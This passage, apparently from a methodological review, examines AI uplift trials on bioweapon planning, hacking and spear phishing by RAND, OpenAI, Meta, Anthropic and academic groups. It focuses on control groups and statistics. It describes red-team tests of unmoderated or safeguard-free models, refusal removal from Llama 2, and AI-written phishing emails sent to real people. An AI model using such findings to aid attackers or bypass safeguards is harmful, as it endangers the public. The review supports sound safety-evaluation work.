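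This finding means that the internet-only participants started from a strong position, which left the model less to add. It also supports part of 1a3orn's complaint about the classroom exercise, since the information was available elsewhere. Yet on four of the five tasks, very few people in either arm scored 9 or 10. Finding the right sources was evidently easier than turning them into a complete answer in 20 to 30 minutes, the average time per task. A better model could help people turn sources into complete answers even if it contained no information that the web lacked. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found far larger gains over an internet-only control with 2025 models.

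OpenAI suspected that the real obstacles to bioterrorism are access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one, since the information is easy to find and bioterrorism is rare. It later joined a study of biological capabilities at Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024).

OpenAI's later assessments did not always include a control group. For o1, OpenAI gave six biology experts access to the model for a week and reported that all of them found it significantly more useful than the internet alone. RAND's debriefs had already shown that such opinions can be poor predictors of results. OpenAI has since decided to treat gpt-5-thinking as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry under its safety framework.

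### Why the result differed from RAND's

RAND had found slightly lower scores with a model than without one. OpenAI suggested that its own result was more positive because it used the helpful-only version of GPT-4, a larger sample, and a different scoring rubric, and because individuals completed its tasks in hours, whereas RAND's teams worked for weeks. None of these reasons concerns the control groups' tools, which both studies describe as internet-only.

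OpenAI's most convincing reason is the model version. Refusals had limited the help from one of RAND's two models, and OpenAI's students, whose model also refused, gained much less than its experts. But RAND did not name its models, so nobody outside RAND can check how they compared with GPT-4. RAND also could not simply have copied OpenAI's design because, as Walsh notes, funding a non-profit does not by itself give its researchers access to unreleased or modified models.

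Time may matter too. A model that saves people searching should help most when they have half an hour per question. RAND's teams had up to 80 hours per member, enough for people with only the internet to catch up. If this explanation is right, the control arms had the same web but different amounts of time to use it.

A larger sample makes an estimate more precise but does not, on average, make it higher. OpenAI's student gain of 0.25 is well inside the range of effects consistent with RAND's scores, and its expert gain of 0.88 is just outside it. The comparison is rough, because RAND's judges scored whole plans on a nine-point scale and Gryphon's graders scored short answers on a ten-point one. Even so, chance could account for much of the difference between the two studies.

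## Meta's hacking and attack-planning studies of Llama 3

Meta planned to publish Llama 3's weights, so it could not limit an unrestricted version to vetted experts, as OpenAI could with GPT-4. Outside developers had already removed the refusals from Llama 2 for about $200. When Meta released Llama 3 405B, the largest version, in July 2024, it reported two uplift studies, one on hacking and one on planning chemical and biological attacks. Neither found a significant gain over using the internet.

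The two comparisons have different flaws. In the hacking study, people had the same tools with and without the model, but everyone worked without it first. The planning study compared separate teams, but the teams with the model also had software and a library of papers that the control teams lacked.

### The hacking study

Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe the hacking study in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, alongside other security tests. The participants were 62 Meta employees, of whom 31 were experts and 31 were novices. Experts had backgrounds such as professional penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's consent), hacking contests or certificates in offensive security. Everyone else counted as a novice, but all volunteers had to know how to use a Linux terminal, so the novices were technical people who had not specialised in attacking computers.

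Each participant spent one hour attacking a practice machine using a search engine but no AI. After a break of five to ten minutes, they spent another hour attacking a different machine using a search engine and Llama 3 405B. The design is within-subjects, so the control arm is every participant's first hour. Both machines came from Hack The Box, a company that hosts deliberately vulnerable computers for training, and its users had mostly rated them as easy. Wan and colleagues divided an attack into four phases: finding out what services the target runs, spotting a weakness, getting in, and taking full control.

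In both hours, participants worked from an attack machine with hacking tools already installed. This is a sensible baseline, since real attackers have those tools too and a control with only internet access would have been artificially weak. Participants knew the target's network address and the goal but not the machine's name, which made it harder to look up a published solution. The model may have had an advantage here, because if its training data included solutions to these machines, it could have drawn on them without being given the name.

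Wan and colleagues prohibited participants from using language models in the first hour. Proctors were on a video call throughout, and the study lead later read transcripts of what participants typed in the terminal, though these would not show which web pages participants opened. Wan and colleagues name Google and Bing as examples of the search engines participants could use, but do not say how they handled the AI answers that both had begun to include.

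In the second hour, participants used a chatbot that could not run commands, so they copied text between the chat window and the terminal. Wan and colleagues call this model "unmoderated" and the one in their phishing simulation "helpful-only", but do not say whether the terms mean the same thing. If the unmoderated model still refused some requests, the study would understate what an attacker could get from the published weights.

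### Why the order of the stages matters

Let $u$ be the model's average effect on a participant's score, and $o$ the effect of working in the second hour instead of the first. The study can measure only their sum:

$$\text{second hour} - \text{first hour} = u + o$$

Wan and colleagues randomly assigned half of each group to start on one machine and half to start on the other. Any difference in the machines' difficulty therefore cancels out on average, but the order effect $o$ remains.

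Participants attacked the second machine with the model's help after spending an hour on the first without it, and this order could have biased the results in either direction. They had warmed up and may have learned techniques that worked on the second machine, which would make the model look better than it was. Fatigue would make it look worse, as would time pressure, because some sessions ran late and participants may have had meetings to get to. Wan and colleagues acknowledge the learning and the time pressure.

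Meta could have separated the two effects by having half the participants use the model first. The change from the first hour to the second would then be $u + o$ for those who used the model second and $o - u$ for those who used it first, and half the difference is $u$. This works only if nothing carries over from the hour with the model, and participants may well remember what they learned from it. Meta's fixed order avoids that problem. A cleaner solution would have been a third group that worked both hours without AI, since its improvement would estimate $o$ directly. Amazon's later trial also lacked such a group.

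A smaller problem is that the model went down between the two stages for seven of the 31 experts. They did the second stage on a later day, so for them $o$ also includes the effects of rest and anything they read in the meantime.

All the participants worked for one company, and the 12 sessions used the same two machines over two weeks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* lists information sharing between participants who know each other as a risk in uplift studies. Wan and colleagues kept participants apart during the sessions but do not mention any steps to stop them from talking afterwards.

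### What the hackers achieved

| | Novices (31) | Experts (31) |
|---|---|---|
| Phases completed with the model, compared with the first hour | 39 against 32 (22% more) | 6% fewer |
| Average time saved on phases completed in both hours | 9 min 12 s | 1 min 44 s |
| p-value for the difference between the hours | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Said the model helped "quite a bit" or "a lot" | 16 | 12 |
| Said they learned faster with the model | 22 | 17 |

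The difference is not significant for either group. The 31 novices completed, on average, about one of the four phases in each hour, and none took full control of a machine, with or without the model. These results are close to a floor effect, at least for the later phases.

Wan and colleagues call the uplift "negligible" for both groups, but the novice data do not support so strong a word. Treating each of the 124 phases as an independent yes-or-no outcome gives a risk ratio of 1.22, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 1.8. This calculation is rough, but it gives almost the same p-value as the published test. The results are therefore compatible with no uplift, a modest loss, or a gain of more than half. Wan and colleagues say elsewhere that the study could detect only large effects, and that its size depended on how many proctors, volunteers and Hack The Box accounts were available.

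Wan and colleagues may have made their study less sensitive than it needed to be by using a *log-rank test*, which compares how quickly two groups reach an event and accounts for people who never reach it. The ordinary form of the test treats the two groups as different people. Here they were the same people, so the ordinary test loses the precision of a within-subjects design. The paper does not mention adjusting the test for this.

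The average time savings include only people who completed the same phase in both hours, so a novice who completed a phase only with the model's help is left out of the average. Meta scheduled 85 people, and 62 completed both stages. If some of the others left after a discouraging first hour, the remaining novices were probably more able than the original group.

Participants' opinions of the model had little to do with their results. Most novices thought it had helped them, but the correlation between saying so and working faster with it was 0.04. The only survey result that stayed significant after a Bonferroni correction was that novices found the work less mentally tiring with the model. One expert wrote that the AI was as bad as they were at hacking this kind of machine.

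The firmest finding, which does not depend on the control arm, is that no technically competent beginner could take over an easy machine within an hour, even with an unmoderated model. That was reassuring about Llama 3 in 2024, though an attacker has more than an hour.

### Planning chemical and biological attacks

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's main technical paper on the model, summarises the hacking study in a paragraph and then describes the planning study. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a chemical or biological attack, covering the stages from obtaining an agent to delivering it. Some teams paired people with no formal training, and others paired people with some training and practical experience in science or operations.

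Each team used either the internet alone or the internet and Llama 3 (70B or 405B). In the paper, Meta does not say whether it assigned the teams at random, whether control teams could open a public chatbot, or whether the model refused requests. Experts in biology, chemistry and operational planning scored each stage of each plan for qualities such as accuracy, detail and likelihood of success. They then went through a Delphi process for revising scores, similar to the one RAND's judges followed, and Meta pooled the results into one score per plan.

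The plans written with Llama 3 were not significantly better. Meta found the same when it looked separately at the two versions of the model and at chemical and biological scenarios. It judged the risk from releasing the models to be low.

This result is hard to assess because the paper does not give the number of teams, their scores or a confidence interval. It mentions a preliminary study and a "robust power analysis" but not how large an effect the full study could detect. The subgroup results add little reassurance because they come from fewer teams. The paper also gives no separate result for the untrained teams. Such a result would have been useful because RAND had no untrained control team and OpenAI's students were not strictly novices.

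### What the extra documents do to the comparison

The teams with Llama 3 had a model that could search the web, read PDF files, run Python code and use Wolfram Alpha, a calculation service. Meta had also used a keyword search to find relevant scientific papers and loaded hundreds of them into the system, so the model could look up passages while answering. Control teams had to find any papers themselves within their six hours.

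The study therefore compares the web with a package of model, documents and software. If the teams with Llama 3 had done much better, it would have been impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the model and how much from having the papers ready. To isolate the model's effect, Meta would have had to give the control teams the same papers in a searchable folder and the same software.

The extras matter less when the result is null. If they helped or made no difference, the model alone cannot have added more than the whole package did. A convincing null result for the package would therefore also be one for the model, and a stronger one than a test of the bare chatbot could give. This assumes that the papers did no harm, but a keyword search selects papers by their wording, and a model that relies on poorly chosen papers might do worse than one that searches the live web. The larger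 problem is that readers cannot judge how convincing the null result is without the missing numbers.

Testing the package also makes sense because anyone who downloads Llama 3 can connect it to a search engine and a folder of papers, so a test of the bare chatbot could miss some of what a determined user would gain. For a decision about releasing weights, the package is arguably the right treatment arm. Comparing it with a control arm that lacks the papers shows how much better off someone is with this system than with a browser, but not how much the language model contributes. The paper's conclusion about "usage of the Llama 3 model" does not clearly distinguish between the two.

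### Later hacking studies with human comparison groups

Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) avoided Meta's fixed order in *Decompiling the Synergy*. They studied reverse engineering, which means figuring out what a program does without its source code, a skill both attackers and defenders need. The 24 novices and 24 experts each worked on two challenges in random order, and the researchers switched off the AI features for one challenge, also chosen at random. In the control condition, participants still had a browser, a text editor and a professional decompiler, which turns a finished program back into something like readable code.

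The researchers graded participants' written explanations and measured how much they understood per unit of time. AI raised the novices' rate by about 98%, to roughly the experts' level. The experts gained almost nothing, and false leads from the model sometimes hurt their search for vulnerabilities.

The pattern resembles Meta's, with gains for novices and none for experts, but the novices' gain is much larger. The random order makes practice an unlikely explanation. The AI features were built into the decompiler, so participants did not have to copy text back and forth, and the models were newer. The control condition may have been weaker because the team mainly recruited people who already used language models for reverse engineering, so working without AI may have meant giving up a familiar tool.

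Other researchers have kept the fixed order. In the defensive tasks of *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025), participants worked first without AI and then with it. They improved significantly at spotting network intrusions, but some of that improvement could come from practice.

Contests offer much larger samples but weaker controls. NeuroGrid, a 72-hour competition on Hack The Box, had separate categories for human-only teams and teams that used AI agents under human oversight. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that about 73% of 120 AI teams solved at least one challenge, compared with 46% of 958 human-only teams. That is a risk ratio of about 1.6, but nobody assigned the teams to their categories. Teams that set up an AI agent for a contest may already be more committed or more skilled.

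The accounts of NeuroGrid also differ on who gained most. According to Help Net Security, the advantage in solving challenges was largest among lower-ranked teams. *Stop hiring like it's 2025*, a summary by the organiser, Hack The Box, reports the strongest gains among elite teams, with up to 4.1 times the output, and says that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. Both accounts can be true, because top teams solve most challenges anyway, which leaves little room for their solve rate to rise, but they can still get faster.

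The only person in the treatment arm of *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) was one of the two researchers, a computer science student new to hacking. She attempted past contest challenges with an AI agent, and the study compared her results with survey answers from 29 people who had tried the same challenges. Only 31% of them said they had no experience of using AI in their work, so the comparison group was not free of AI. Schachner and Wachter present this as a case study and did not run significance tests.

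*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) had no control arm, but its results bear on how Meta delivered its model. The researchers gave an AI assistant to 41 competitors in a 24-hour university contest with newly written challenges, which reduced the chance that a model had seen the solutions. Poor prompts and missing context often held the teams back more than limits in the model's reasoning did. The researchers also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human teammates, and the best would have placed second overall. Meta gave its participants no guidance on how much to use the chatbot, so the uplift it measured partly reflects how well they used it.

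### RAND's randomised hacking trial

Among these, the largest randomised trial is *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial, and RAND ran it between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the 157 participants could use leading AI models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half worked without AI. Each participant worked under only one condition, so the order of conditions could not affect the results.

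Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish. Nearly everyone failed the harder ones with or without AI, another floor effect. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among more technical participants. Aguirre and colleagues describe their uplift estimates as generally not significant.

An 18-percentage-point gain would matter in practice, but a trial of this size could easily miss it. If 20% of novices succeeded without AI, detecting a rise to 38% would take about 100 novices per arm by the usual sample-size formula. The trial had fewer than 80 people per arm, and only some were novices.

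The novices gained most on the opening questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people enough basic skill or motivation to keep going. Refusals reduced the benefit. Half of the participants with AI had at least one request refused, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. So the trial measured how much public products helped with their safeguards in place, whereas Meta had tested an unmoderated model.

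Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs commands itself instead of telling a person what to type. Using models available in April 2026, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The human participants had worked for up to eight hours. The prompts to Claude Code contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and a person stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

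The researchers ran the agent themselves and no novices took part, so this was not an uplift trial. The targets also had no defenders watching them, which Sperisen and colleagues see as a reason to build harder tests. The earlier trial still offers a comparison for the harder attacks, where people almost never succeeded, either without AI or with 2025 chatbots. On those attacks, the agent's advantage would look about equally large against an internet-only control and an existing-AI control using 2025 chatbots.

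## Academic spear-phishing experiments

*Phishing* messages trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away information. *Spear phishing* tailors the message to its recipient. Several research groups have sent AI-written emails to real people, with random assignment and a control arm, whereas Meta's phishing test of Llama 3 was a simulation.

Participants in these experiments receive emails rather than write them. Control participants get a comparison email, and the main outcome is the *click rate*, the share of recipients who click the link. In RAND's and OpenAI's studies, the control participants showed what people could do without the model. In a phishing experiment, the researchers set that baseline by choosing the comparison email, which can be ordinary spam or an expert's best work. Two experiments led by Fredrik Heiding of Harvard included both, so readers can compare the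 same AI-written emails with either control.

### The 2023 experiment with GPT-4

For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues recruited 112 people through flyers and mailing lists at a university. The participants expected targeted marketing emails and had listed their hobbies, favourite brands and newsletters in a sign-up survey. The researchers used the answers to choose one lure for everyone, a Starbucks gift card.

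Each of the four groups got a different version of the offer. The generic email was an existing scam aimed at Starbucks customers. GPT-4 wrote the AI email from a short prompt, and the email did not name the university. The researchers wrote the expert email by hand, following the V-Triad, a set of rules for making a phishing email credible and relevant to its reader. They made the combined email by applying the same rules to GPT-4's output. Anyone who did not click got the same email again three days later.

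| Email | Clicked, of all recipients | Clicked, of active recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 19% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 30% | 44% |
| Expert (V-Triad) | 69% | 79% |
| GPT-4 and V-Triad | 43% | 81% |

Recipients counted as "active" if they clicked or answered a later survey, so people who didn't click counted only if they answered the survey. Dividing the first column by the second shows that about 87% of the expert group was active, but only 53% of the combined group. The combined email does better than the expert one only when its inactive recipients, nearly half the group, are excluded. The first column is the better basis for comparison because it keeps the random groups intact.

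Schneier on Security's *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, written for a general audience, gave one figure each for GPT-4 (37%), the V-Triad (74%) and the combination (62%). These are midpoints between the two columns, so none is the click rate of an actual group.

Heiding, Schneier and colleagues put the human effort at 590 minutes for all 112 recipients, compared with 5 minutes with GPT-4 alone. They did not time anyone gathering information. The journal version, *Devising and detecting phishing emails using large language models* (2024), explains that they used the time participants spent on the sign-up survey as a stand-in.

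### The 2024 experiment with individual research

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) recruited 101 people in much the same way, but participants gave only their affiliation and field of work. The generic email began as spam from the researchers' own inboxes. Mail programs blocked early drafts, so the researchers toned down the wording until the email got through.

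The researchers wrote the expert email themselves, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research projects, and sent the same text to the whole group. They knew the recipients were students and university staff but did not research them individually.

In the AI arm, a tool built on GPT-4o searched the web for each recipient and compiled a profile, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet used it to write a personal email without human editing. In a fourth group, the researchers could correct the AI's work. They changed the text of 48% of those emails, usually by a few words.

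Three of 26 people (11.5%) clicked the link in the generic email, compared with 13 of 24 (54.2%) for the expert email, 14 of 26 (53.8%) for the AI emails and 14 of 25 (56.0%) for the AI emails with human corrections.

Heiding and colleagues concluded that AI had caught up with human experts within a year. Between the two experiments, the AI emails gained about 24 points and the expert emails lost about 15, so more than a third of the narrowing in the gap came from the control arm's decline. The lure also changed, and the AI emails went from one shared text to individually researched messages. The comparison between years cannot separate the effects of these changes from improvements in the models.

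### One set of AI emails, two controls

The table compares each experiment's fully AI-written emails with both controls, counting all recipients.

| AI emails | Control | Difference | Risk ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, GPT-4 (30%) | Generic (19%) | +11 points | 1.58 | 1.83 |
| 2023, GPT-4 (30%) | Expert (69%) | −39 points | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.8%) | Generic (11.5%) | +42 points | 4.67 | 8.94 |
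| 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (53.8%) | Expert (54.2%) | −0.3 points | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the 2023 experiment, uplift was positive against one control and strongly negative against the other. In the 2024 experiment, based on the same 14 clicks, AI either made phishing nearly five times as effective or added nothing, depending on the control. The paper on the 2024 experiment reports both comparisons in its abstract, but the figure "350% better than the control group" reflects only one of them.

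The four estimates vary in certainty. In 2024, the gain over the generic email was clearly real, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 65 points. The risk ratio is much less certain because only three people clicked the generic email. One more click would have cut it to 3.5, and one fewer would have raised it to 7. The evidence that AI matched experts is weak, since the data are consistent with AI doing anywhere from 28 points worse to 27 points better. The 11-point gain in 2023 could easily be due to chance.

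A formatting error also affected the 2024 expert arm. In the journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) report that in 11 of the 24 expert emails the link covered a whole block of text instead of a few words. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked. Of the 13 who received the email as designed, 5 clicked (38%), which is 15 percentage points below the rate for the AI emails. The researchers suggest that the error may have made the email look more human, or that the difference is noise, which it could well be with so few people.

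Each control used a single text, one to represent generic phishing and the other expert work, and different texts could have produced quite different click rates. The researchers had expected fewer than 5% of recipients to click the generic email. If 5% had clicked, the risk ratio for the AI emails would have been about 11.

### A trial with 7,741 employees

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run as part of a German technical university's mandatory phishing training. Staff knew that test emails would arrive sometime in the following weeks. The researchers set the university's spam filter to let the emails through.

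The researchers generated the AI spear-phishing emails with small open models on their own hardware. For each recipient, the models summarised up to five web pages and wrote a personal email. The human control was much closer to this process than in 2024. A senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote to 100 randomly chosen people, using the same number of web pages, with five minutes to read them and two minutes to write. The study also used two generic emails, a password-reset template from earlier training and a survey invitation written by GPT-4o.

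Recipients clicked in 330 of the 3,177 AI spear-phishing emails delivered, or 10.4%, while the click rate for human spear-phishing emails was 24.2%. The paper reports 10.0% for the AI emails because it divides by emails sent, although its other main rates divide by emails delivered.

Czybik and colleagues write that AI spear phishing "almost triples" the click rate of generic phishing. But most people in the generic groups were employees about whom a web search had found nothing. They could not have received a personalized email, and they clicked less often than others. The fair comparison is with the 600 employees with public information whom the researchers randomly assigned to the generic emails.

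| Control email | Control click rate | Risk ratio for AI spear phishing |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by GPT-4o, all recipients | 3.7% | 2.8 |
| Generic, by a human, all recipients | 4.1% | 2.5 |
| Generic, by a human, recipients with public information | 4.9% | 2.1 |
| Generic, by GPT-4o, recipients with public information | 6.8% | 1.5 |
| Spear phishing by a human | 24.2% | 0.43 |

Pooling the two fair generic groups gives a risk ratio of about 1.8 (95% confidence interval roughly 1.25 to 2.5), a real effect but well short of tripling. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where two of the authors work, reports 2.4. The paper also gives 2.74, the ratio one gets by pooling the human and AI spear-phishing emails and comparing them with all the generic emails.

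The gain in clicks came almost entirely from people with little or moderate public information. Among those with the most, 6.3% clicked the AI spear-phishing emails, compared with 5.6% and 5.3% for the generic ones. The researchers found that the models paraphrased more and kept fewer concrete details when profiles were longer.

The AI emails were less than half as effective as those from a human who had researched each target, whereas the 2024 results showed parity. Weaker models probably explain part of the difference, since the researchers got better profiles from ChatGPT in a small side test. The stronger human control probably explains part of it too. Czybik and colleagues treat the human rate as an upper bound for what better models could achieve, but one researcher spent only seven minutes on each email, so better models could exceed that rate.

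Other comparisons with professional writers also had mixed results. In *Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), AI-written internal emails at a large organisation worked about as well as those by communications professionals. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* gives 2023 success rates of 4.2% for its human experts and 2.9% for AI. According to SecurityWeek, AI was 24% ahead by March 2025. Hoxhunt, which sells phishing training, kept refining its AI agents, so this trend reflects its engineering as well as better models.

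### Which control fits which attacker

The generic email is the right control for a criminal who would otherwise send the same spam to everyone. AI makes it practical for that criminal to personalize emails, and the uplift in clicks is probably large. The expert email is the right control for a skilled attacker who already researches each target. In the best evidence, AI emails range from doing much worse than expert emails to doing equally well, and AI helps this attacker mainly by saving time.

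None of these experiments measured how much AI helps a novice write convincing personal emails. That would require novices to write emails with and without a model, as in an ordinary uplift study. The AI arms also relied on considerable expert labour. Heiding and colleagues used a carefully tested prompt of more than 2,000 characters and estimated that building their tool took about 260 hours. An untrained person with a chatbot might do much worse.

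An existing-AI control would use emails written with an older model. The trial in Germany comes closest to separating the effect of fluent writing from the effect of tailoring emails to their recipients. GPT-4o's generic email did about as well as the human template, so fluent writing alone added little, and most of the gain came from tailoring.

### Cost per email and what follows a click

Click rates don't account for the money or time spent on each email. In the German trial, the AI emails cost about three cents each, or about 30 cents per click. The researcher spent 11 hours and 40 minutes on 100 emails, or about 29 minutes of skilled work per click. An attacker with thousands of targets would choose the AI emails even though each one is less likely to succeed.

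Cost comparisons also depend on the control. Heiding and colleagues estimated that AI could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their table of hourly profits assumes 15 minutes of work for every generic email and 30 minutes for every expert email, although everyone in each of those groups received the same text. Thirty minutes spread over 24 recipients is 75 seconds each, close to the one minute the table allows for an AI email. The researchers do point out that a shared expert email would not work on a larger and more varied population, where AI should have a real advantage. Their 2023 study spread the 15 minutes for the generic email over all 112 recipients.

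A click is only the first step in an attack, so Heiding and colleagues estimated how much money clicks would yield. They used conversion rates from legitimate marketing, between 0.6% and 7.9%, because they found no credible figures for phishing. Their model leaves out espionage and sabotage, where one click by the right person may matter more than thousands of others. Some researchers avoid measuring clicks. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) instead compares people's ratings of AI-written emails with their ratings of real phishing emails, because testing the emails on their intended targets would raise serious ethical concerns.

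The German university's spam filter let everything through by arrangement, and in 2024 the researchers used only a generic email that mail programs accepted. Real spam often doesn't arrive, so the generic controls in both experiments were probably more effective than ordinary bulk spam. Per email sent, the uplift from AI over ordinary spam could therefore be larger than either experiment found, if the AI emails still got through.

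## Anthropic's trials on planning to acquire biological weapons

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has run trials in which people write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, some with Claude and some without. The score of the control group, which works without Claude, can affect a decision about safeguards. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy assigns each model a safety level, and a model at AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) needs stronger protection against misuse and theft than a model at ASL-2. The ASL-3 threshold for weapons is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The trials check for that ability.

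### An earlier trial against Google

Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card* (2024) reports an experiment in which people below expert level answered advanced questions relevant to biological weapons. The control group had only Google. Anthropic had set a warning line in advance at an increase of more than 25% in accuracy over Google alone. People using Claude 3 without safeguards were faster and slightly more accurate than the control group, but the gain in accuracy did not cross the warning line. People using the version with safeguards were neither faster nor more accurate than the control group.

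Anthropic didn't publish the scores or the number of participants, so outsiders can't judge how reliable the "minor uplift" finding was. The threshold of a 25% increase is also ambiguous. If the control group had scored 40%, a 25% increase could mean a score of 50% or 65%.

### The planning trials of 2025

In February 2025 Anthropic published results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a *system card*, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks. Participants had 12 hours over two days to write a complete acquisition plan. Some were Anthropic employees and others came from an outside company, Sepal AI, and each pool had its own control group.

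Three months later, Anthropic ran a similar trial for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each group had 8 to 10 people from the contractors Sepal AI and Mercor, who were given up to two days. In both rounds, the treatment arm used Claude with its safeguards removed, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

| Trial | Control mean | Mean with Claude | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
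| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Sepal participants | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | about 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | about 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |

The multiplier is a risk ratio calculated on average scores instead of success rates. The Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 trials share one control group. Anthropic does not say whether the control participants worked at the same time as the Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 groups, or whether it assigned people to groups at random. The Sonnet 4 group used an early version of the model that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

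Neither card describes the participants' training in any detail, though both refer to novices. A related trial in Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had 24 participants with backgrounds in science or engineering but no experience in biology. Anthropic describes this trial as a new version of the one it ran for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the earlier outside participants probably had similar backgrounds.

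The control groups had "basic internet resources" in both rounds, and Anthropic gives few other details. In February it wrote that control participants had no access to a model, which makes this an internet-only control, but it does not explain how it kept them from using public chatbots or the AI answers in search engines. Anthropic writes in both cards that participants could use "any software tools", but does not specify whether that included the control group. Any AI use by the control group would have raised its score and lowered the multiplier.

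### From a multiplier to a safeguards decision

Anthropic's threat analysis set two thresholds. An uplift multiplier of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and one of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. Anthropic derived these thresholds for a "real-world" trial that would also test hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. It then applied them to written plans, reasoning that this was cautious because a written plan is a much weaker test.

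Most of the company's tests are *rule-out* evaluations, which can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability but not that it has one. Anthropic considered Sonnet 4's 1.70 low enough to help rule out ASL-3. Opus 4's 2.53 was also under the 2.8 line, but Anthropic judged it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out ASL-3. Findings from Deloitte's specialists, who had questioned Opus 4 over three days, supported this judgment. They saw substantially increased risk in parts of the acquisition process, although the model still made critical errors.

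Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution, without concluding that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold, and released Sonnet 4 under ASL-2. It ruled out ASL-4, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes, for both models. Every participant in the trial, with or without Claude, made at least one error that would have made the plan fail, which the trial counted as a critical failure.

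The 2.53 multiplier compares how much of the rubric each arm's plans covered. A ratio of success rates can't be calculated, because every plan had critical failures and neither arm produced one that would work. Nobody knows how rubric coverage translates into a real attacker's chance of success. Anthropic acknowledges this uncertainty and relies on a probabilistic model for its estimates.

### A few points in the control arm

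Dividing by the control mean makes the multiplier sensitive to small changes in it. Let $T$ be the treatment arm's mean score and $C$ the control arm's:

$$R = \frac{T}{C}, \qquad \frac{dR}{dC} = -\frac{T}{C^2}$$

For Opus 4, with $T = 63$ and $C = 25$, each extra point in the control mean lowers the multiplier by about 0.1. The table keeps Opus 4's score at 63% and varies only the control mean. The last column gives the multiplier for a treatment arm that scores 100%, the assumed maximum.

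| Control mean | Multiplier for Opus 4 | Highest possible multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.15 | 5.0 |
| 22.5% | 2.80 | 4.4 |
| 25% (reported) | 2.52 | 4.0 |
| 27% | 2.33 | 3.7 |
| 30% | 2.10 | 3.3 |
| 38% | 1.66 | 2.6 |

(Anthropic's 2.53 presumably comes from unrounded scores.)

Opus 4 would have reached the 2.8 threshold if the control group had scored 2.5 points lower. The two control groups in February differed by 3 points, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 8 to 10 people per group.

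Anthropic does not explain its ± figures. If they are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4's multiplier runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. Other readings of the figures would make it wider. About six-sevenths of the uncertainty comes from the control arm, because both arms have the same spread and it is a much larger share of the control score of 25 than of the Opus 4 score of 63. The trial therefore could not show whether the multiplier was above or below 2.8, so it was reasonable for Anthropic to treat an estimate slightly below 2.8 as insufficient to rule out a higher one.

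Anthropic could have narrowed the interval most cheaply by recruiting more control participants. The difference between the arms (38 points for Opus 4) would also have been a more stable measure, since a one-point error in the control mean changes it by only one point.

The last row of the table estimates how a control group using existing AI might have scored. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier became 1.53 when Deloitte updated its rubric. With a control mean of 25%, that implies a score of about 38% for people using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Opus 4's multiplier over them would be about 1.65. If 38% were the control mean, even a perfect plan would score only 2.6 times as high, so no model could have reached 2.8. The estimate is rough because it combines results from two trials, and because the public version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had safeguards that the tested version lacked. Still, Anthropic's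 thresholds make sense only against a weak control arm, and they would need replacing if the control group could use good chatbots.

The rubric affected the multiplier about as much as the control arm did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's multiplier was about 2.1 in February but fell to 1.53 under Deloitte's new rubric. This could happen if control plans earned more credit, if plans written with Claude earned less, or both. Anthropic does not give the regraded scores, so the cause is unclear. It kept its thresholds at 2.8 and 5 even though the rubric had changed. If the old rubric would have raised Opus 4's multiplier in the same proportion, it would have been about 3.5, well over the lower threshold, but nobody outside Anthropic and Deloitte can check this.

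### The criticism from Epoch AI

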